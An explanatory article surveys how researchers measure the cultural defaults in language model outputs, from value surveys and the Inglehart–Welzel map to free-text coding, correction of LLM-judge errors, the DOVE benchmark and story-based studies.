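# Measuring cultural defaults in what language models write

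## What is a cultural default, and what do surveys say about it?

A cultural default is the cultural setting, reference or norm that a language model supplies when the prompt specifies none. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text in reply to a written request, the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a wedding and names no country, religion or language. The model still has to fill in the couple's names, whether they or their families chose the match, whether the ceremony takes place in a church or a temple courtyard, whether the bride wears white or red, what the guests eat, and who pays. If a mother objects and her daughter marries anyway, the story will usually suggest that one of them was right. A human writer fills such gaps from the life around them. A model has no such life to draw on, but it fills the same gaps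 for users all over the world.

These choices involve symbols, norms and values. Symbols, such as the dress, the surname and the dish, are things that people link with a particular culture. Norms are shared expectations about conduct, for instance that guests bring money in an envelope or that a couple ask their parents first. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) uses the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as "core conceptions of the desirable" and distinguishes them from morals, which involve judging conduct right or wrong. In the wedding story, the question of values is whether a marriage belongs chiefly to the couple or ties two families together. Symbols are easy to count, while norms and values take interpretation, and the three may suggest different cultures within one story. A bride called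 Priya and a hall full of marigolds will register as Indian in any count of names and objects, but the count won't show whether the plot sides with her or with her parents.

A model's ability to describe a culture is also separate from the culture it defaults to. A model might describe a Yoruba wedding accurately on request but never write about one otherwise. Researchers test the ability with cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as a person from a named country or culture, and test the default by leaving the country out. A good result on one test is no evidence about the other, and a narrow default doesn't necessarily mean the model can't describe other cultures.

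### The questionnaires and the map

Much of the early evidence about models' cultural leanings comes from questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. The largest is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. Its interviewers ask a representative national sample in each society the same standardised questions on topics such as religion, family, work, politics and tolerance. Researchers often merge it with its European counterpart, the European Values Study, and call the result the Integrated Values Surveys. The World Values Survey's seventh wave closed with a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth started in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page. The studies below therefore compare models with human answers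 from 2023 or earlier.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized these data in a chart with two axes, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how freely people plan their lives without regard to obligations to kin, as the daughter does when she marries against her mother's wishes. Societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end put more weight on tolerance, gender equality and participation.

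Ten questions fix a country's place on the map. They cover:

- happiness, trust in other people and national pride
- respect for authority, and whether the respondent has signed a petition
- the importance of God in the respondent's life
- whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable
- which goals the country should pursue, and which qualities children should learn at home

Analysts standardise the answers and run a principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers which capture the most variation. They keep the first two sums, PC1 and PC2, and rescale them:

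x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, researchers ask it the same ten questions, standardise its answers with the human means and standard deviations, and apply the same weights. Cultural distance is then the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point. The map summarises differences between countries much better than differences between people, since its two components capture more than 70% of the variation among country averages but 39% of the variation among individual respondents.

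Other studies use the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist whose first survey, as Arora and colleagues recount, drew on 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries. The current version has six dimensions:

- power distance: how readily people accept unequal power
- individualism: whether personal choice outranks obligations to the group
- uncertainty avoidance: how uneasy people are with ambiguity
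- masculinity: how far competition and achievement outrank care
- long-term orientation: whether people favour future rewards over tradition and the present
- indulgence: how freely people gratify their desires

Each of Hofstede's dimensions uses four survey questions to give a country a score from roughly 0 to 100. The GLOBE project, which also came out of management research, has nine dimensions. It keeps power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and splits collectivism into institutional rewards for collective action and loyalty to one's family or organisation. It adds gender egalitarianism, assertiveness, and orientation towards the future, performance and humane treatment of others. GLOBE's researchers also asked respondents to rate their society both as it is and as it should be, which separates practices from values, unlike Hofstede's scores. The benchmark *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) applies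 these dimensions to language models.

### Why countries stand in for cultures

All of these instruments treat the country as the unit because survey organisations draw national samples and publish national averages, and because a prompt can name a country in one word. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, on his own site, acknowledges considerable variation within countries and compares its world maps to rough climate maps. Arora and colleagues paired each of 13 languages with a single country, and note that this ignores speakers elsewhere, including diasporas.

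The human survey data is also thinnest in places where it matters a good deal. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that missing answers cluster on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They also found that, of the 40 countries they tracked between about 1999 and 2023, all but four moved more than slightly on the map. They note that a two-axis picture of values leaves out norms, practices, identities, meanings and institutions.

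"Western" is a loose label too. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) charts differences in values among people from three Western countries with broadly similar ideologies. The United States sits well below most other rich countries on the vertical axis because Americans report more religious belief and national pride. A model could therefore be called "Western" because it lands close to Sweden, yet still be some way from the United States.

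### Five GPT models take the survey

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) set the pattern for this research. The researchers put the ten map questions to five models, all from OpenAI, released between May 2020 and May 2024. Each prompt told the model that it was an average human being answering a survey, gave it a closed-ended question with the permitted answers, and told it not to explain its answer. For the question on abortion, the only valid reply was a number from 1 to 10. Because wording can sway a model, the researchers wrote ten versions of the opening line, with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen" in place of "average human being", and averaged the resulting positions. They tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI withdrew the model before the others were ready. They compared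 the models with survey data from 107 countries and territories, collected from 2005 to 2022.

They then repeated the exercise with cultural prompting, changing the opening line to describe a person born and living in a named country. They measured how far the answers were from that country's real position.

| Model | Nearest country (distance) | Farthest country (distance) | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
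|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | — | — | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Tao and colleagues concluded that all five models express values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The results on the horizontal axis support this well, since every model landed towards self-expression. The models were scattered on the vertical axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o leaned secular, GPT-4-turbo leaned traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 sat near the global average, with no trend over time. The three countries closest to each of the four later models were mostly Nordic or small, rich European ones, though GPT-4's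 included Australia and New Zealand. The United States was not among them, so if these scores show an "American" default, it doesn't match the values of the Americans surveyed.

Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the English prompts, skewed training text, and the values of a US-based development team. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

Cultural prompting worked unevenly. For Jordan, it cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the national average from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could produce answers close to Jordanian ones but did not do so by default. For Finland, it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. The distance also rose for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra, and for Taiwan, where it was larger to begin with. GPT-4o's default answers resembled Finnish ones on ten questions even though the model was poor at simulating Finns, so a short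 distance to a country is weak evidence that the model's answers draw on that country's culture.

### What newer models do

All five GPT models are now outdated, so the study is best read as a baseline. The closest to a repeat is Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which ran the ten questions on 12 models. These included GPT-4o again, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a range of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two models refused at least one question, so they could not be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39) and GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18).

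Nguyen and Ahmad count this as a robust replication of the Western bias. The direction does replicate, but half the map is a broad region that includes both Uruguay and Sweden. Within that half, the ten models ranged from 0.88 to 6.05 horizontally and from −1.72 to 3.96 vertically, which is hardly a cluster around any group of countries. Changing only the prompt's tone could move one model by 2.4 units.

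In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the map. They plot this position for only one model, so it does not establish that defaults in general have moved from Protestant to Catholic Europe. When they named a country instead, the answers moved towards that country's position but did not reach it.

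For their wider tests, they used 12 models from five families (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3) and survey questions beyond the ten used for the map. With ordinary prompts, error was low for the United Kingdom and markedly higher for countries such as Ghana. They also simulated 2,000 respondents for each prompt and found that these clustered together, many at exactly the same point, while real respondents from a single country spread widely. They got better predictions when the prompt described an individual respondent's values, and adding the person's nationality to that description made only a modest difference.

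Daryani and colleagues give the clearest view of the gap between default and prompted behaviour in recent large models. In work reported in September 2026, they asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus how a population would divide over the possible answers, first for "a population of adults" and then for the adults of a named country. Their scale is more compressed than that of Tao and colleagues, with the average country 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When no country was named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' true positions. Answers exactly at the centre would have been closer, at about 0.40 units. The population these models assume by default is therefore off-centre, though the direction can't be determined from the average distance.

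Naming the country reduced the mean distance by 61% to 71%, to between 0.15 and 0.24. For the three GPT-4 models of 2023 and 2024, it reduced the distance by 35% to 39%. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in countries, scoring and prompts, but it suggests that models have become much better at reproducing a country's values on request. The remaining errors do not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The models placed Iran most accurately, while four of the five countries they placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, two of them among the world's richest large economies. Three of the four models still placed countries further towards self-expression than the survey data warrant, Qwen3.6-Plus most of all. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no such shift.

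### Why look beyond surveys

People ask chatbots to draft emails, write toasts, or help them decide whether to take a job far from their ageing parents, but seldom to rate the justifiability of divorce from 1 to 10. Survey prompts also require the model to pose as a human respondent without explaining itself, conditions that ordinary use lacks. Tao and colleagues caution against applying their results to everyday use. People's answers to value surveys correlate with what they do, which is the reason to trust the surveys. The same correlation can't be assumed for a language model, which may arrive at its answers quite differently from a person.

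Another problem is that the ten questions cover values and a little conduct, but no symbols. We can't tell from a model's answers on God, abortion and national pride what it will name the bride in a wedding story, which city she will live in or what her guests will eat. Finding out these details requires asking the model for a story and reading it.

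## How can values be inferred from free text?

A single wedding story is weak evidence, because the same model may set the next one in another country. Researchers therefore treat a cultural default as a distribution: the share of a model's outputs that falls into each category, such as Indian, Nigerian or American settings. They estimate it in five steps:

1. Write prompts that contain no cultural cues.
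2. Collect many outputs for each prompt.
3. Code the texts, which means giving each one labels that a researcher can count.
4. Add the labels up into shares.
5. Compare the shares with a human reference, such as national survey averages or essays by people from a known country.

### Prompts and samples

Prompts without cues are hard to write. *Location Not Found* (2026) uses questions whose answers depend on a place that the user never mentions, such as the legal drinking age or the start of the fiscal year. A model that answers "21" for the drinking age has probably assumed the United States. But some of the questions contain cues about the place. "How many terms can the prime minister serve?" rules out countries without a prime minister, such as the United States, and a question about the national "soccer" team uses a word that most British people wouldn't.

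The prompt's language is also a cue, and because every prompt must be written in some language, researchers can only vary it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven models on 60 questions about public rules and services, in both English and Chinese. It repeated each question under three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), which produced 2,520 answers to code.

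The task matters as much as the wording. In unconstrained generation, the model writes free text for an ordinary task, such as a story or a travel plan, without being asked to take a stance. This comes closest to everyday use, but many of the texts won't touch on the value the researcher is studying. A forced open-ended question tells the model to take a clear position in its own words, without giving it answer options. This always yields something to code, but users seldom ask such questions.

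Repeated sampling is necessary because a model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7 and five samples per prompt. Its prompts covered 125 topics and 193 nationalities, which produced more than 120,000 children's stories from each of five models. Every prompt named a nationality, so the stories show how models adapt on request, not what they write by default. The same coding methods would work for either.

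*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and another 50 with no nationality in the prompt. Fifty stories are enough to detect a strong default but not to measure it precisely. If half of them have American settings, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and a setting that never appears in 50 stories could still account for nearly 6% of the model's output. More samples of the same prompt would reduce this error but wouldn't show whether the default holds for other topics.

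### Four ways of coding a text

The simplest approach is to count cultural markers, meaning words tied to a particular culture, such as personal names, dishes, festivals and places. A researcher can start from a ready-made list or let the texts supply one. Bhatt and colleagues did the latter, scoring every word by its normalised pointwise mutual information with each nationality:

NPMI(w, c) = log[ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] / −log p(w, c)

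Here p(w, c) is the probability of finding word w together with culture c, and p(w) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. The score is 0 if the word is no more common in that culture's stories than expected by chance, and 1 if the word and culture only occur together.

To decide how many high-scoring words to treat as markers, Bhatt and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a story's nationality. They then deleted words from the top of the ranking until the classifier could no longer tell the stories apart, which took 9–17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. The remaining text shared more multi-word sequences across nationalities than the full stories did, which suggests that the models were filling in a common template. In their illustration of such a template, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice, Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket, and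 both go back to return the extra change.

This scoring measures differences between cultures, so it can't detect a default that all the stories share. If every story ends with a child following her own dream, the word "dream" will score near zero for all 193 nationalities, even though that plot may be the most culturally loaded part of the stories.

A second approach keeps the survey question but drops its answer options. A researcher might ask the model whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce, let it write a paragraph, and have a person or another model choose the survey option that best fits the paragraph. The result is on the same scale as real respondents' answers, so it is easy to compare with a country's. But models often decline to take a side. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers agree, 10 disagree and 60 set out both positions. Agreement is 75% if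 the researcher drops the undecided answers and 30% if the researcher keeps them. Because this choice can reverse the result, readers need to know how a study handled undecided answers.

The coding instructions in *VAL-Bench* (2025) allow a response to count for more than one value. GPT-4.1 first lists up to five values that a "yes" to the question would support. For each response, the coding model then describes whether the response agrees and which values it supports. An affirmation anywhere in the text counts, even if the response doesn't put that value first, so a paragraph that defends both national preference and equal treatment can count for both.

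An LLM judge is a language model that scores or labels another model's text, usually with a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, has a rubric for answers that default to the United States. The judge first checks the user's question for explicit cues to a country, such as the name of a US state, a W-2 tax form or Medicare. If it finds none, it checks whether the answer treats American regulators as the main authorities, dollar amounts as universal norms, or American licences or insurance schemes as standard. For example, if a user asks whether savings are safe when a bank fails, an answer that gives $250,000 of cover without qualification scores 0. An answer scores 1 if it includes a prominent warning that the figure is American or advice to check local rules.

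Others can dispute and reuse such rules because they are explicit, but the rules only detect what their writer thought to look for. The *WildSEEK* steps target American signals, so they would miss an answer that assumed British law without saying so. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, human coders instead recorded the country or region each answer mainly assumed, which can reveal a default nobody expected. Some projects use several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks, as *LLM-GLOBE* does with its jury of models.

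The remaining approach extracts value phrases without a preset list. *Values in the Wild* (2025) prompts a model to read a conversation and name the values that the AI assistant expresses, in one to four words each. The model looks for values that the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing, especially where it had discretion, and answers "none" if it finds no clear case. The researchers then organise the phrases into a hierarchy. This approach can find values that no questionnaire covers, but it also produces many near-synonyms, and the result depends on how researchers group them.

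The phrases may not capture anyone's values. *AI and My Values* (2026) tested value inference on people, because researchers can show them the result. Participants chatted with a model, which then inferred a profile of their values. They compared it with their profile from an established questionnaire, without knowing which was which. Most participants (75%) preferred the questionnaire's profile, and 25% preferred the model's. The inferred profiles did well on questions that participants found ambiguous and badly on values that had never come up in the chat. Values can also be missing from stories, so the absence of religion from a model's stories doesn't show that the model is secular.

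### Comparing two distributions

After coding, the researcher has two lists of shares, one for the model and one for the human reference. A common way to compare them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P and Q are the distributions and M = (P + Q)/2, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

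where KL(P, M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all categories of p × log₂(p/m). With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common.

In an invented example, the couple's wishes prevail in 80% of a model's wedding stories and the family's in 20%, while stories by human writers split evenly. So P = (0.8, 0.2), Q = (0.5, 0.5) and M = (0.65, 0.35).

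KL(P, M) = 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.078

KL(Q, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) ≈ 0.068

JSD = (0.078 + 0.068)/2 ≈ 0.073 bits

The divergence doesn't show which way a model differs from the human writers. A model that favoured the family in 80% of its stories would also be 0.073 bits from them, so the divergence alone can't show that a model leans towards individualism. Small samples also inflate it, particularly with many categories, because two random batches of stories from the same source will rarely match exactly. Splitting the human texts in half and measuring the divergence between the halves gives a sensible baseline.

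Jensen–Shannon divergence also treats all categories as equally different from one another. If human writers stress devotion to parents and a model's text stresses family harmony instead, the divergence is as large as if the text had stressed personal freedom. This matters far more with two hundred categories than with two.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a rate

All these comparisons take the labels as correct. When a model does the labelling, some of them will be wrong, and the mistakes don't simply cancel out. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the proportion of true cases that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the proportion of other texts that it wrongly labels as cases. Together they determine the rate that the researcher observes:

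observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and states that it requires a nonzero denominator. The denominator is zero when the judge applies the label to cases and non-cases at the same rate, because its labels then carry no information about which are which.

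Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge reads 200 wedding stories and marks those in which the couple's wishes prevail. They prevail in 100. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it marks 90 of these, and a false positive rate of 0.2, so it also marks 20 of the other 100. The measured share is therefore 110 out of 200, or 55%. The formula corrects this to the true share, (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50.

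The same judge's error would be much larger than five points for rare categories. If only 2% of the stories were true cases, it would report about 21%, and nearly all of the stories it marked would be mistakes. If more than two-thirds were true cases, it would report too few. The judge would also make models' defaults look more alike than they are. Two models with true rates of 30% and 60% would appear to have rates of 41% and 62%.

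To find the two error rates, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of texts that both people and the judge have labelled. Its size limits the precision of the corrected figure, however many stories the judge labels. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' calculations, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and the observed rate is 30%. A 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 human-labelled examples.

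The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the calibration texts as on the texts under study. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly when researchers compare models. Fiedler had two judges mark exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the gap between sensitivity and false positive rate for one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. When one model's calibration was used for both, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence. Judging cultural values leaves more room for uneven errors than marking exam answers, which are either right or wrong. A judge might, for example, recognise deference to parents more readily in English than in Korean. It is safer to calibrate separately for each model and for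 the human texts.

With more than two categories, the two error rates become a table of how often the judge gives each label to texts of each true category. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the ends of a six-point scale, a fault that would also distort the mapping of free answers to survey options. The judge put about 312 of 1,000 items in the fourth category, when 250 belonged there. The correction lowered the estimate to about 265 but made estimates vary more from run to run. For a list of 213 values, the table would have more than 45,000 cells, far too many to fill with human labels.

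### DOVE: comparing essays with essays

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, introduced DOVE, which uses a scheme of 213 values. DOVE extracts value phrases from what models write on a topic and from what people in a given country have written on it, then compares the two using a distance that allows for similarity between values. It does not use a survey.

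The human reference consists of 15,213 documents on 824 topics: 7,277 from the United States, 4,951 from China, 1,662 from Japan and 1,323 from South Korea. Every topic has at least one document from each country. Most of the documents are blog posts, essays and answers from question-and-answer sites. The topics include the qualities of a good partner, beliefs about the afterlife, and how parents should manage their children's internet use. Two annotators checked 100 topics and agreed that all of them could elicit values. In 73.5% of their judgements, they said the topic could reveal differences between countries.

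The next step is to build a value codebook, a list of named values for labelling texts. Lee, Yi and colleagues derived theirs from 10,676 texts, most of them from the human documents and about 15% written by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 first wrote out the values in each text as short sentences, such as one about an author who favours clear rules for children's use of technology. An embedding model then turned each sentence into a list of numbers, placing sentences with similar meanings close together. About 1,300 clusters of neighbouring sentences became the first codes, and a language model named each one.

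Many of these codes overlapped. "Filial Respect", "Filial Piety" and "Filial Reverence" all appeared in the first version. To shorten the list without losing too much, the researchers borrowed from rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing data at the cost of some detail. They looked for the codebook that minimises

reconstruction error − β₁ × H(codes within a document) + β₂ × H(codes across all documents)

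The researchers give GPT-4.1 nano only a document's topic and the names of its value codes, and have it write a new document from them. The distortion is the reconstruction error, which is how much the new document differs from the original. If the codes have captured what the author cared about, the two documents should be fairly similar.

H is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when everything falls under one code. The middle term has a minus sign, so it favours documents with several codes, since most essays express more than one value. The last term penalises spread across the whole collection, which discourages a long list of rarely used near-duplicates. Lee, Yi and colleagues also describe it as encouraging use of all the codes, but with the plus sign in their formula, it discourages even use. The weights, β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.08, set the balance between the terms.

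No one can solve this directly, so the procedure repeatedly scores the codebook and revises it. Each round splits overused codes that reconstruct their documents badly and merges rarely used codes with their nearest neighbours. For instance, it merged "Altruistic Helping" and "Selfless Service" into "Prosocial Service", and split "Curious Openness" into "Intellectual Curiosity" and "Intellectual Openness". Four rounds reduced the list to 213 codes, including "Filial Devotion", "Personal Freedom" and "Everyday Joy".

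To label a new document, GPT-5.2 extracts its value sentences, and the system spreads each sentence over the codes closest in meaning. The results are mostly sensible. However, when an American blogger wrote that people should believe whatever they like about death, the system coded the post as 29% Personal Freedom, 24% Embracing Uncertainty and 15% Time Autonomy, although none of the four sentences GPT-5.2 extracted concerns time. In a check of 50 documents, four annotators with a background in psychology judged the codes adequate in 92.4% of cases. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 had captured all of a document's core values 80% of the time. These checks indicate how often the labeller makes mistakes, but they do not correct the final scores for them.

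The distance is a form of optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, in this case the human distribution into the model's. If each distribution is pictured as heaps of earth, one for each value code, the work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. In DOVE, two codes are close if they have similar meanings and often occur in the same human documents. Replacing Filial Devotion with Family Harmony should therefore take less work than replacing it with Personal Freedom, a distinction that Jensen–Shannon divergence misses.

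"Unbalanced" means that some earth can stay where it is, for a penalty, so a few unusual blog posts don't force earth to be moved a long way. A further term smooths the solution and makes it quicker to compute. Smoothing would otherwise leave each distribution at a distance above zero from itself, so the researchers subtract half of each distribution's self-distance. They then convert the result to a score on which higher means closer.

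This distance captures diversity within a country only to a limited extent, although Lee, Yi and colleagues present it as a way to do so. They average the value codes over all of a country's documents before comparing countries. A country where everyone cares equally about family and freedom would therefore have the same average as one where half the people care only about family and half only about freedom. The two could differ only through the part of the distance calculation that depends on which values occur together. The researchers acknowledge that they treat each country as a single unit and do not model its subcultures.

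### What DOVE's 31.56% means

Lee, Yi and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 22 billion parameters, three from each of the four countries. The American models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b. The others included Qwen3-14B from China, CALM3-22B from Japan and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B from South Korea. These small models are all far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

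All 12 models scored closest to the Korean texts, and the American texts ranked third or last for every model, including the three American ones. Taken at face value, these scores contradict the claim of a Western default. But the Korean and American texts come from different kinds of websites, so a higher Korean score may reflect the style of Korean blogging as much as Korean values.

To test the scores' validity, the researchers checked how well they predict performance on another task. They compared DOVE with five existing benchmarks that use closed-ended or short-answer questions. The last column gives the average correlation between a model's closeness to a culture on each benchmark and its performance on the other task.

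| Method | What the model does | Questions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOVE | Writes a text on each topic | 824 | 31.56% |
| CDEval | Chooses between two options based on Hofstede's dimensions | 2,953 | 23.56% |
| World Values Survey | Answers as respondents with given age, sex, education, class and marital status | 36 | 16.20% |
| NormAd | Judges whether behaviour is socially acceptable | 140 | 0.90% |
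| GlobalOpinionQA | Answers multiple-choice opinion questions | 1,342 | −13.05% |
| NaVAB | Picks or judges national value statements (China and US only) | 28,099 | −20.77% |

In their plain-language summary for ICML, the researchers say DOVE predicts "culturally related model behavior", which here means detecting offensive language. They used one dataset each in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, plus D3CODE, a set of English comments that people from all four countries had rated. A positive correlation means that models whose essays resemble Chinese essays, for example, also tend to be better at spotting what Chinese readers find offensive.

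A correlation of 31.56%, or about 0.32, is weak and corresponds to roughly 10% of the variation in performance. Each dataset has only 12 models to correlate, so a single correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.75, which is compatible with no relationship.

The published scores also show that the correlations behind the average vary widely. They are about 0.39 for the Chinese dataset, 0.37 for the Japanese, 0.33 for the Korean and −0.10 for the American. The Chinese figure depends on one model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, which did far worse than the others at detecting offensive Chinese; without it the correlation is about 0.02. The fifth, 0.59 for D3CODE, comes from pooling all four countries. Pooling produces a correlation even if closeness to a culture doesn't predict which models do better, because Korean scores are high on both measures, while Chinese scores are low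 on D3CODE and fairly low on DOVE. Within single countries, the D3CODE correlations average about zero. Using that average instead would lower the headline figure from 0.32 to about 0.20.

DOVE's results on other tests are mixed. Its scores are stable, with a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's α, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 across different subsets of topics and 0.99 across repeated runs. But they hardly agree with the other benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.06. The researchers also tried cultural prompting on gpt-oss-120b, which should bring its essays closer to those from the named country. The Chinese prompt raised the Chinese score by 20%, but the Japanese and Korean prompts raised theirs by only about 2%, and the American prompt lowered the American score by 2%.

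The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The correlation fell to 5.49% without the codebook and to 13.16% with a simpler distance. Removing only the redundancy terms reportedly left it at 21.54%, but the model scores published for that version are identical to those for the version without a codebook, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

The 31.56% is therefore some evidence that long texts contain a cultural signal that short answers lack, at least for these small models and this task. It does not validate DOVE's ranking of countries, because a model can recognise Korean insults without writing essays that express Korean values. A more direct test would be to show readers in each country unlabelled essays by models and by people from their own country, and ask them which essays express values they recognise.

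## What do stories and other creative writing reveal?

Research on the values in models' free writing is older than ChatGPT. In 2021, researchers from several countries asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize a set of laws, speeches and philosophical texts. A faithful summary keeps the original's position, so a changed position must have come from the model. They reported in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) that GPT-3 often replaced a text's values with ones closer to majority opinion in the United States.

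The starkest example from Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues began with an excerpt from Australia's firearms legislation, which treats owning a gun as a privilege that must give way to public safety. GPT-3 turned it into a warning of "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense". They later published the number of runs behind each example in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). Of the six outputs for this excerpt, one reversed the law's values, four kept them reasonably well, and one blamed the Greens.

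The outputs were less faithful to other texts. In a passage from *The Second Sex*, Simone de Beauvoir mocks men who want a woman to resist a little before she gives in. Six of nine outputs changed the passage's values, and one became dating advice about women's taste for dangerous men. In a 2015 speech, Angela Merkel defended taking in refugees. Ten of 20 outputs changed the speech's values, including one that called for limits on immigration.

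The label "American" fits the gun example best. In the World Values Survey, 69.5% of Americans but 51.2% of Australians put freedom before security. The label fits the Merkel example less well, since GPT-3 wrote that output in German and many Germans also wanted limits on refugees in 2015. The excerpt from Merkel's speech described the refugees' exhaustion and appealed to constitutional principles, but didn't say how many people Germany should admit. The researchers inferred part of the excerpt's "original" value from the rest of the speech.

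GPT-3 also worked differently from today's chatbots because OpenAI had trained it mainly to continue text, and on the web an indignant comment is a likely continuation of a gun law. The altered summaries may reflect who argues about such laws online as much as any national outlook. Johnson and colleagues call their examples illustrative, not representative. They also report that GPT-3 better preserved the values in UN and UNESCO documents, although in 2022 they had listed a UN convention on women's rights among the texts it altered.

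### Which cultures do models mark as foreign?

In the GPT-3 tests, the source text supplied a culture and the model sometimes overrode it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing a default in *CULTURE-GEN*. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete sentences about a neighbour, such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The eight topics included food, clothing, music, exercise and the picture on the front door. Most prompts began with a sentence giving the neighbour one of 110 nationalities, which the "culture-agnostic" prompts omitted. They collected 100 short completions per topic for each nationality, and another 100 per topic without a nationality.

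They then extracted the dishes, garments, singers and other items in the completions and linked them to countries. For Llama and Mistral, an item counted as a country's symbol if it appeared in that country's completions and the model gave the pairing an above-average probability. They had no access to these probabilities for GPT-4, so they counted every item it produced for a country as a symbol of that country.

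The culture-agnostic completions of GPT-4 and Mistral overlapped most with the symbols of Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. This overlap can arise from activities that aren't distinctive to those countries. Mistral produced swimming for 46 nationalities, and jogging also counted as a symbol of many countries. If a model has Danes jogging, Mongolians riding horses and a neighbour of unstated nationality jogging, the default overlaps with Denmark but not with Mongolia. The measure therefore shows which nationalities a model describes in the same way as people in general, a kind of cultural default that a count of Danish objects would miss.

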